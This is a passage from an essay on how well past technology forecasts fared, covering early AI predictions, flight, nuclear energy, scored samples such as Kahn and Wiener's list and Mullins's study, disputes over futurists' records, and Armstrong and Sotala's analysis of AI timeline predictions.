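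The most extravagant quotation from the period is probably not authentic. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and, according to one historian, wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

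Minsky later said that he had really agreed with John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, so he may not have held it in 1970. The safest course is to omit the *Life* quotation and judge Minsky by what he published in 1967.

I. J. Good based his 1970 forecast on counts of neurons and components, and he had made earlier ones. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine of more than human intelligence around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date slipped by about 15 years. The ranges he gave in those two years both turned out to be too early.

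Mainly to find out how many people shared this optimism, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field and looked up many of the forecasts in their original publications. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early AI papers gave no timescale, and doubters had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, who asked of Minsky's bets, "how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines as intelligent as adult humans within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

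Someone at the time could have found good reasons for doubt. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a RAND report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", to which AI researchers hardly responded. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but judged it largely correct about the methods of the day. He guesses that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had read for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits that he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years went.

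In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for the British government's research council. One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search after five steps, but 10²⁰ after twenty. Programs that worked on toy problems in demonstrations could therefore fail on real ones. After his report the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and American military funding fell at about the same time. Historians disagree about how deep this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

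The boom of the early 1980s was driven mainly by companies buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to narrow tasks. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser found little talk in this period of machines with general intelligence arriving soon. A collection of published forecasts that he consulted has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The collection is weak evidence, since its compilers included many forecasts simply because they were easy to find. But Muehlhauser also quotes senior researchers of the 1980s warning their younger colleagues against overclaiming.

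If he is right, the 20th century had only one period in which leading AI researchers widely expected human-level machines within a few decades, and the commercial boom that followed overpromised about narrow products. Melanie Mitchell's cycle of overconfidence and disappointment includes both, so the record of failed forecasts of human-level AI would be shorter than the cycle suggests. Much of that record comes from a small group of founders who knew one another and shared the same assumptions.

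### Flight

The Wright brothers recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that between 1885 and 1900 many people thought the age of flying was at hand. One reason was that engines had improved. Introducing Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Octave Chanute, a civil engineer and glider pioneer, said engineers had decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light motor. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but motors had since become much lighter.

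Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, worked on the engine first. In 1894 he ran a steam-powered biplane weighing over three tonnes along a track in Kent, with guard rails to hold it down. Its engines produced about 360 horsepower, and the machine lifted hard enough to break a rail and wreck itself. It had enough power to fly, but Maxim had no adequate way to balance or steer it in the air. He gave up after spending $100,000. Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Percy Pilcher in Britain worked on gliding instead, and both died in crashes.

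Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896 and later received $50,000 from the War Department to build a full-sized machine. His superb engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 4 pounds per horsepower. The aircraft fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. After the first crash, *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take from one to ten million years. According to *American Heritage*, the Wrights made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, nine days after the second crash, the longest covering 852 feet. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 15 pounds per horsepower.

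The astronomer Simon Newcomb was the best-known scientific sceptic. In 1901 he wrote that carrying even one person through the air at will would require a new metal or a new force, and in October 1903 he again argued that the prospects were poor. His main argument came from geometry. If a designer makes a flying machine k times as long, with the same shape and materials, its weight grows by k³ but its wing area by only k². A large machine therefore has more weight for each square foot of wing. The relation is correct, but lift also depends on speed:

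L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A machine ten times as long as a model can support itself by flying √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. It needs more power for its weight, as Newcomb could have said, but better engines were already supplying that. He had found a real cost of size and treated it as a prohibition.

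Wilbur Wright's own pessimism is harder to dismiss, since he knew more about flying than almost anyone. *Not Within a Thousand Years*, a history of the brothers' 1901 season, explains what went wrong. Their new glider, with a 22-foot wingspan, was the largest anyone had tried to fly, but it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. When Wilbur twisted the wings to turn, the glider sometimes swung the opposite way, and one crash split his forehead. A glide of 386 feet impressed Chanute, but the brothers went home in August thinking they had failed.

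Accounts differ on what Wilbur said on the way home. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives two versions. In one, Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly." In the other, Wilbur predicted that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. The most quoted version is Wilbur's own recollection that he told Orville "man would not fly for fifty years". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints it without a source, but other writers trace it to a speech in Paris in November 1908. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so the fifty-year and lifetime versions roughly agree. Orville's thousand years may reflect Wilbur's mood better than the number he gave. All three predictions were far too pessimistic, as the brothers flew 28 months later.

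Two of the worst problems Wilbur faced in August 1901 turned out to be easier to fix than he could have known at the time. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes. They also found that a constant in the standard lift formula, which engineers had taken as 0.005 for over a century, was nearer 0.0033. The correction lowered the expected lift by about a third, which explained much of the shortfall. A movable rudder on their 1902 glider cured the swing in turns.

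In the Paris speech, Wilbur Wright added that he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions since 1901, but he had not avoided them all. In a January 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by an earlier prediction that nobody else would independently solve the problem of flight in less than five years. His French rivals had predicted that they would surpass the Wright brothers within three months, but after two years they still had not. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, but Wilbur had already shown his aeroplane in France by then, so it is hard to say whose forecast was right.

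### Nuclear energy

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, many times the energy of the proton that caused it. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the beam consumed millions of times more energy than the reactions released.

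Rutherford had this kind of experiment in mind when he spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day, *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The wording comes from reporters, and other newspapers printed it differently. He may have been less certain in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official responsible for defence planning, later recalled Rutherford advising him to keep an eye on the subject.

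Albert Einstein made a similar judgement in December 1934. A Pittsburgh newspaper reported that he compared the effort, with its low hit rate, to shooting at birds in the dark in a country with few birds. A stronger remark attributed to him, that there is "not the slightest indication" that nuclear energy will ever be obtainable, is usually dated 1932 and is harder to trace.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was in London when he read the report of Rutherford's speech. He later said that it annoyed him, and that he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw how to avoid the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered at Cambridge the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave out two, the reaction could sustain itself without a beam. When each reaction causes k more, one reaction leads to kⁿ reactions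 in the nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, grows if k is above 1, and is steady, or critical, if k is exactly 1.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and he spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, which do not. Also in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium and almost certainly split it without realising. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence for fission, the splitting of uranium, which neither Rutherford nor Szilard had predicted.

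Early in 1939 Fermi still called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's is the only forecast in the four cases with a clear probability, and a single outcome cannot show that an estimate of ten per cent was wrong.

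Less than four years later, Fermi himself ran the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago that went critical on 2 December 1942. IAEA's *When the Atomic Age Began* (1967) calls this the usual starting date of the atomic age. The value of k was about 1.0006 and the power only about half a watt, but the experiment showed that the reaction could be controlled. A reactor in Idaho first generated usable electricity in December 1951, lighting four bulbs.

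Rutherford gave no date, so his forecast was too late only because he seemed to rule the technology out. He was right that bombarding nuclei with accelerated particles would not produce useful power. But, at least as the newspapers reported it, he wrongly extended that conclusion to every way of transforming atoms, much as Verne's Captain Nicholl went from one gun to every method of launch. H. G. Wells had done better in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and the first atomic engines enter industry in 1953. Wells had no method for choosing those years, so their match with the real dates is mostly luck.

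### What the choice of cases hides

These cases are split evenly between forecasts that were too early and too late only because they were chosen to include both. Experts would look like habitual optimists if the list had four more failed promises, or timid if it had four more sceptics of machines that soon worked. Neither list would show what share of forecasts go wrong, because that also requires counting the ones that came true.

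People rarely collect accurate forecasts. In the same 1961 discussion in which Pierce doubted Minsky, Shannon said that within a decade engineers would almost certainly shrink transistor circuits about as much as the transistor had shrunk vacuum-tube circuits. The integrated circuit proved him right, but few people quote the remark. GAO (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, warned that the nation should not look to fusion for its near- or mid-term energy needs. That was also correct, but it seldom appears beside Bhabha's two-decade forecast.

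The same selection affects the people in each case. Simon and Minsky have come to represent the AI researchers of their day because they published bold forecasts, while many of their colleagues published none.

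## Large samples of old forecasts, scored

Several times since the 1970s, researchers have collected the forecasts in a body of writing, regardless of how they turned out, and checked as many as they could. In most of the broad collections, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true. Individual forecasters' scores range from almost zero to 100%, partly because scorers judge forecasts differently.

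### Predictions for the twentieth century

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Counting those still in progress was generous, since the predictions were between 36 and 86 years old when he published.

Wise also found that general technical expertise improved predictions little, if at all, and that expertise in the specific field did not improve them. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

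In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight technologists and futurists score the list.

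*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that each judge marked every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still come true. A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, which is a stricter test than a majority vote. If five of eight judges give a forecast a 2 and the other three give it a 3, the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

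About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst marks to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence from the ground. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. One likely reason is that computing followed a steady, measurable trend.

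Kahn and Wiener didn't give probabilities for individual items, but Muehlhauser estimates roughly what they believed. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the first list a probability above 83%.

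The Brier score shows how costly such confidence was. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, and saw 45 of them happen, would score

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

A person who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant between 65% and 90%. Even at 65%, the score is 0.29, still worse than 0.25. It is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions, though Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

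### Which methods did better

The US Department of Defense started the largest scoring effort because it wanted a benchmark for new forecasting methods. Its contractor, the Tauri Group, first checked 310 technology forecasts and then enlarged the sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

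Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the team's findings in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including method, time horizon, field and publication type. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts had the highest share of predictions that came true at some point, but quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and the data did not explain why.

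Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They included *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports, so many of the forecasts are about population or the economy. Of 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, the analysts could verify 435.

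A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters had given a range, the event had to fall inside it. By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were correct. Among the technology forecasts, 37% were correct.

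| Method | Share correct | Correct forecasts | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 48% | 38 of 80 | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 41% | 15 of 37 | 1 |
| Models | 38% | 41 of 109 | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 30% | 40 of 133 | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 16% | 10 of 61 | 1 |

Two other methods supplied only 15 forecasts between them, too few to compare.

In the table, trends beat experts by three to one, but the last column suggests that this may largely be because the two methods were used on different subjects. Half of the forecasts from quantitative trends come from one United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers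 and may then revise their own. The National Research Council notes that the study asked for breakthroughs that participants thought urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Predicting a breakthrough is harder than predicting how many people will live in cities.

Mullins also compared each method with a random guess. The guesser picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead, and the event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. The window for a correct answer averages about 11 of those years, and Mullins puts the guesser's chance of success at 21%. Quantitative trends clearly did better. Expert opinion scored 17% after Mullins removed some extreme cases, yet the report concludes that every method is better than guessing, because the experts' shortfall was small enough to be chance. That conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to show that the experts did worse than a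 guesser doesn't show that they did better.

The scoring rule also affects what Mullins found about time horizons, because it allows more error in longer forecasts, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one. Under this rule, ten-year forecasts were correct about as often (34%) as those of more than twenty years (36%). With a fixed allowance of three years, the longer forecasts would probably have done worse, as they did in the earlier research for the Department of Defense.

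Fye et al. and Mullins both report that forecasts missed in either direction about equally often. That would contradict the common belief that forecasters promise things too soon, but analysts can measure how early or late a forecast was only if the event has happened. In Mullins's final sample of 423 forecasts, which left out 12 that had missed by more than 23 years, 236 had come true at some point, on average about a year before the predicted date. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years before the predicted date.

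Of the 271 forecasts that failed Mullins's test, 84 described events that happened outside the window, and the other 187 had not come true. A forecast of a device that still doesn't exist is too early by an unknown number of years. If half of the 84 were too early and all 187 unfulfilled ones were too, then 229 of the 271 failures, or about 85%, were too early. That is an upper limit, because some of the 187 concern things like population shares, for which "too early" has no clear meaning. Still, the true share could be well above half, so the finding of no bias applies only to things that eventually happened.

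*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) gives a more favorable picture of long-range forecasting. It reviews predictions that several authors made in the 1990s about the armed forces of 2020 and describes their accuracy as "respectably high", though it was published two years before the forecasts came due.

### What a magazine expected to matter

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) scored forecasts by how much money the technologies went on to make. Every year the editors of *Technology Review*, an MIT magazine, consult experts and choose ten emerging technologies they think will soon have "a profound impact on the economy". Funk took the 40 choices from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 and looked up the size of each market, mostly for 2015.

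Funk excluded seven choices, such as "mechatronics" and "universal translation", as too vague to match any market. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, control of power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. The magazine missed eight technologies whose sales passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk thinks the editors focused too much on university science and too little on products that companies could build by improving existing parts.

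His count of four depends on some generous matching. He found little data on "power grid control", so he searched for "smart grid" instead, and he replaced "data mining" with "big data". Both then passed $10 billion. He did not make similar substitutions for "wireless sensor networks", which could be considered an early name for the Internet of Things, or "grid computing", a forerunner of cloud computing. If he had, the magazine would have six successes and six misses instead of four and eight.

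The results also depend on when the choices are scored, because the editors said only that the technologies would matter "soon". Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk scored it. The commercial boom in large language models came later, so a new count would probably move natural language processing into the top group. Funk compiled his list of eight technologies the editors missed from the business press, with hindsight, and does not claim that it is complete. His figures suggest that most of the editors' choices had little economic effect within ten to fifteen years, and that the editors overlooked some of the largest new markets of the period.

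### The quarrel over futurists

Researchers have also scored the records of individual futurists, and they disagree much more about the results. The economist Tyler Cowen had challenged people who make large claims about the century ahead by asking how well past thinkers predicted the future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had made one such claim, that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for any reputation for accuracy.

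Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and none of their fiction. Its scorers gave a prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prediction that no existing trend supported. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, Clarke did about as well with less impressive predictions, and Heinlein was right about 35% of the time.

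Karnofsky called this record "fine" on his blog, Cold Takes. Leech (2022) wrote in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about technology, reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he also hadn't chosen for accuracy, and found that all of them had poor records. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were too vague for him to give a percentage. Luu then added some people he remembered as having predicted well, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%.

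These results could all be correct, because Luu and Arb scored different people. Asimov may have been a better forecaster than Kaku. But the scores for Kurzweil alone vary so widely that scoring methods must explain part of the difference. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and that another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Counting only the 115 gives 78%, and adding the 12 gives 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found that 7% were correct.

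Two further projects, in 2013 and 2020, scored the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. From both, Karnofsky places Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", with some notable successes but a general tendency to expect change too soon. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual increase was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil had rounded up the current rate and expected it to accelerate.

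Vague predictions leave more room for disagreement. The designer Buckminster Fuller said that the world would adopt a realistic, energy-based system of accounting for wealth, in which wealth could not decay or be lost. Some of his admirers count this as a prediction of Bitcoin, because computers use electricity to create the coins. Luu counts it as wrong, since Bitcoin has hardly any of the properties Fuller described. If a forecaster has only ten scorable predictions, one such disagreement changes the hit rate by ten percentage points.

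Even judges who follow the same instructions can disagree about whether a forecast came true. Albright's judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts to the home but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which is so vague that a judge could count almost any new exercise class as fulfilling it, or count nothing.

Leniency can change a score by even more. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, marked Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations himself. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% were close. Giving half credit for the near misses would raise the score from 49% to about 62%, and giving full credit would raise it to 74%. H. G. Wells's high score also counts predictions that were only partly right. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in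 his 1901 book *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right.

The difficulty of the predictions affects a score as much as the leniency of the scoring. Caplan's perfect score comes mostly from betting against other people's rash claims. Heinlein's 35% includes predictions that nobody would invent time travel, so his record on difficult questions was probably worse. Arb's difficulty ratings were meant to deal with this problem, but they are judgements too. After Karnofsky first drafted his post, Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions to 3, which removed it from the hardest group. Karnofsky disagreed and still considered it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions left in that group.

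Karnofsky also argues that recent forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than those of the Big Three, who were mostly guessing without much study. The recent forecasters have consulted experts, weighed opposing arguments and stated their uncertainty. That should help, but the older samples offer little evidence that effort alone is enough. Kahn and Wiener's book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, and about 45% of their list came true. Gordon and Helmer used a carefully structured procedure, and fewer than one in five of their forecasts were correct. Neither pair did better than Asimov. Their questions may have been harder than his, but nobody has measured this.

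Luu thinks that deep knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones, whereas Wise found that expertise hardly mattered. Wise has the better evidence on this point, because Luu picked his successful forecasters from memory, knowing how their predictions had turned out.

### Letting a language model keep score

Arb's scoring project took about eight weeks of one person's time, most of it spent collecting texts. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Spicer at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether a large language model could extract and mark the predictions instead. He gave two OpenAI models a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. GPT-4o's count of the predictions in the article varied from 6 to 17. The count from o1, a later model, varied less, from 12 to 17.

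In the run that Spicer reports, the model listed 15 predictions and Arb's readers had listed 14. Ten of Arb's 14 had a match in the model's list, and seven of them, half of Arb's total, received the same mark. The model missed a space station and a return to the Moon, perhaps because it had merged them with other predictions about space. Where the marks differed, the model's were usually harsher.

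Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's, and expects that more examples would raise the agreement to about 90%. The model would then imitate Arb more closely, including any leniency in Arb's judgement. The main benefit would be cheaper scoring, which would let a researcher mark the same predictions under both a strict rule and a lenient one, and report both results.

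### Why Muehlhauser learned little from such samples

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from old forecasts, which he had hoped would show how far ahead people can predict. He gives seven reasons, and his criticism extends to the study his employer had commissioned from Mullins.

Vague wording makes some old forecasts hard to score. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. That could mean a single vaccine against everything, which nobody has made, or vaccines against many separate diseases, which doctors were already using in 1964. The same report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942. When a forecast described something that already existed,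 Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading it. They needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation to check 41% of the sample.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which counted people from the age of 15. More than 40% of the forecasts the team tried to assess could not be verified at all, and these might have had a different hit rate from the rest.

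Missing probabilities are a bigger problem, because a hit rate can't show overconfidence unless we know how confident the forecasters were. Most of the old exercises give no degree of confidence, or only words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. Arb did not try to estimate how sure the Big Three were, because Karnofsky was more interested in whether they had made correct, non-obvious predictions.

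Without a baseline, it is impossible to say whether a hit rate is good. Anyone can get a perfect hit rate by making safe predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line drawn through past data.

One forecast in Mullins's sample allows such a comparison. The forecast, made in 1980, was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 0.25 billion too high. Between 1950 and 1975, world population had grown by about 1.6 billion, from about 2.5 billion. Adding another 1.6 billion gives 5.7 billion for 2000, 0.4 billion too low. Repeating the same percentage growth gives 6.7 billion, 0.6 billion too high. The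 forecast was closer than either simple method, so the forecasters had added something useful. The same calculation can't be done for human hibernation, because there was no trend to extend.

Mullins tried to supply a baseline with a random guesser, and Fye and colleagues tried something similar. Muehlhauser finds neither convincing. A random guess makes sense as a standard when a question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same. Open predictions about new machines have no such set, and some of the machines never arrive.

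His other reasons concern why some forecasts do better than others and whether the lessons apply today. Few of the forecasters had a strong incentive to be accurate, and Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who wrote or funded even the best-known exercises had gone back to check them. Almost none of the studies can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the subject being forecast, such as when Mullins compares trend forecasts of population with expert forecasts of breakthroughs. Forecasters today may also have different training, or face different questions, from those of the 1960s.

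### What survives

The evidence of overconfidence is strongest for Kahn and Wiener. Their own wording sets a minimum for how confident they were, and testing their calibration requires no baseline, because it compares what they claimed with what happened. They look overconfident whoever does the scoring, since Albright's 45%, Hines's 49% and even the most lenient count, 74%, all fall short of the 83% they implied. Respected professionals with time and money were therefore much too sure of a long list of technologies, and most of their errors were expecting things too soon. But this is one list by one pair of authors, and many of its items may have failed for a shared reason, such as a general overestimate of how fast research would move in the late twentieth century.

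Comparisons within a single list are also fairly reliable. The same authors wrote all 100 forecasts and the same judges marked them, so differences in authorship or judging can't easily explain why computing did so much better than the other fields. The computing questions may have been easier, but Fye and colleagues found the same advantage in a different sample. Anyone citing the failures of 1967 against a forecast about computers should therefore look first at the computing forecasts, most of which came true.

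A third to a half of long-range forecasts came true under several different scoring rules. These broad hit rates cannot show how skilled the forecasters were, but they rule out the extreme claim, which Peter Bentley made about AI, that predictions are almost always completely wrong. The same samples support the premise, in the argument from past failure, that "most" forecasts failed, though by a smaller margin than the famous blunders would suggest. However, they support it only for forecasts in general, while the premise is about transformative technologies. Most of the scored forecasts concern smaller things, such as better satellites or the size of cities.

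These samples contain hardly any forecasts of human-level AI that can be scored. Gordon and Helmer's report has one of the few, a prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on intelligence tests, or if it beat people at chess. Deep Blue had beaten people at chess by 1997, so a lenient scorer could call the forecast correct, while a strict one would say that no high-IQ machine existed.

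## Surveys and graded forecasts about AI

Researchers have compiled separate collections of forecasts of human-level AI and surveyed thousands of AI specialists about when they expect it. Most of the dates the specialists gave are still in the future, so the clearest evidence about today's forecasters comes from their shorter-term predictions about topics such as radiologists, programming and test scores.

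### Always twenty years away

People joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

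To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, so 2020 to 2045 would have become 2032. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a panel of experts he used the median answer. He didn't adjust dates for AI below or well above human ability, since the two kinds were about equally common. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. This procedure makes the dates comparable but discards information about how sure each forecaster was.

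Thirty-four of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The rest were widely scattered, with seven giving dates after 2100. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012. Most of these were made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and they also tended to put AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasters might well be repeating the older ones' mistakes.

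Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About ten would have fallen that close if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it.

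An unbiased forecaster could also contribute to the cluster around twenty years, so the cluster alone doesn't prove bias. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. As long as she holds this view, she will give AI even odds of arriving within about twenty years, and her date will move a year later every year. But if she had held it in 1950, she would have given only a one-in-eight chance of reaching 2010 without AI, so by 2010 she would have had good reason to lower the 3.4%.

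Most of the forecasts in the cluster must be wrong, because they were made over six decades and AI can arrive only once. But the cluster doesn't show which ones are wrong. A 2012 forecast that AI was 16 to 25 years away, for example, put its arrival between 2028 and 2037, which is still in the future.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the mistake, and both men accept the correction. They had apparently read a column labelled "expert authority" as a list of experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date. As a result, Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, did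 not. The 95 predictions are also not all independent, because some people made more than one. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both groups for this reason.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the forecasters did.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
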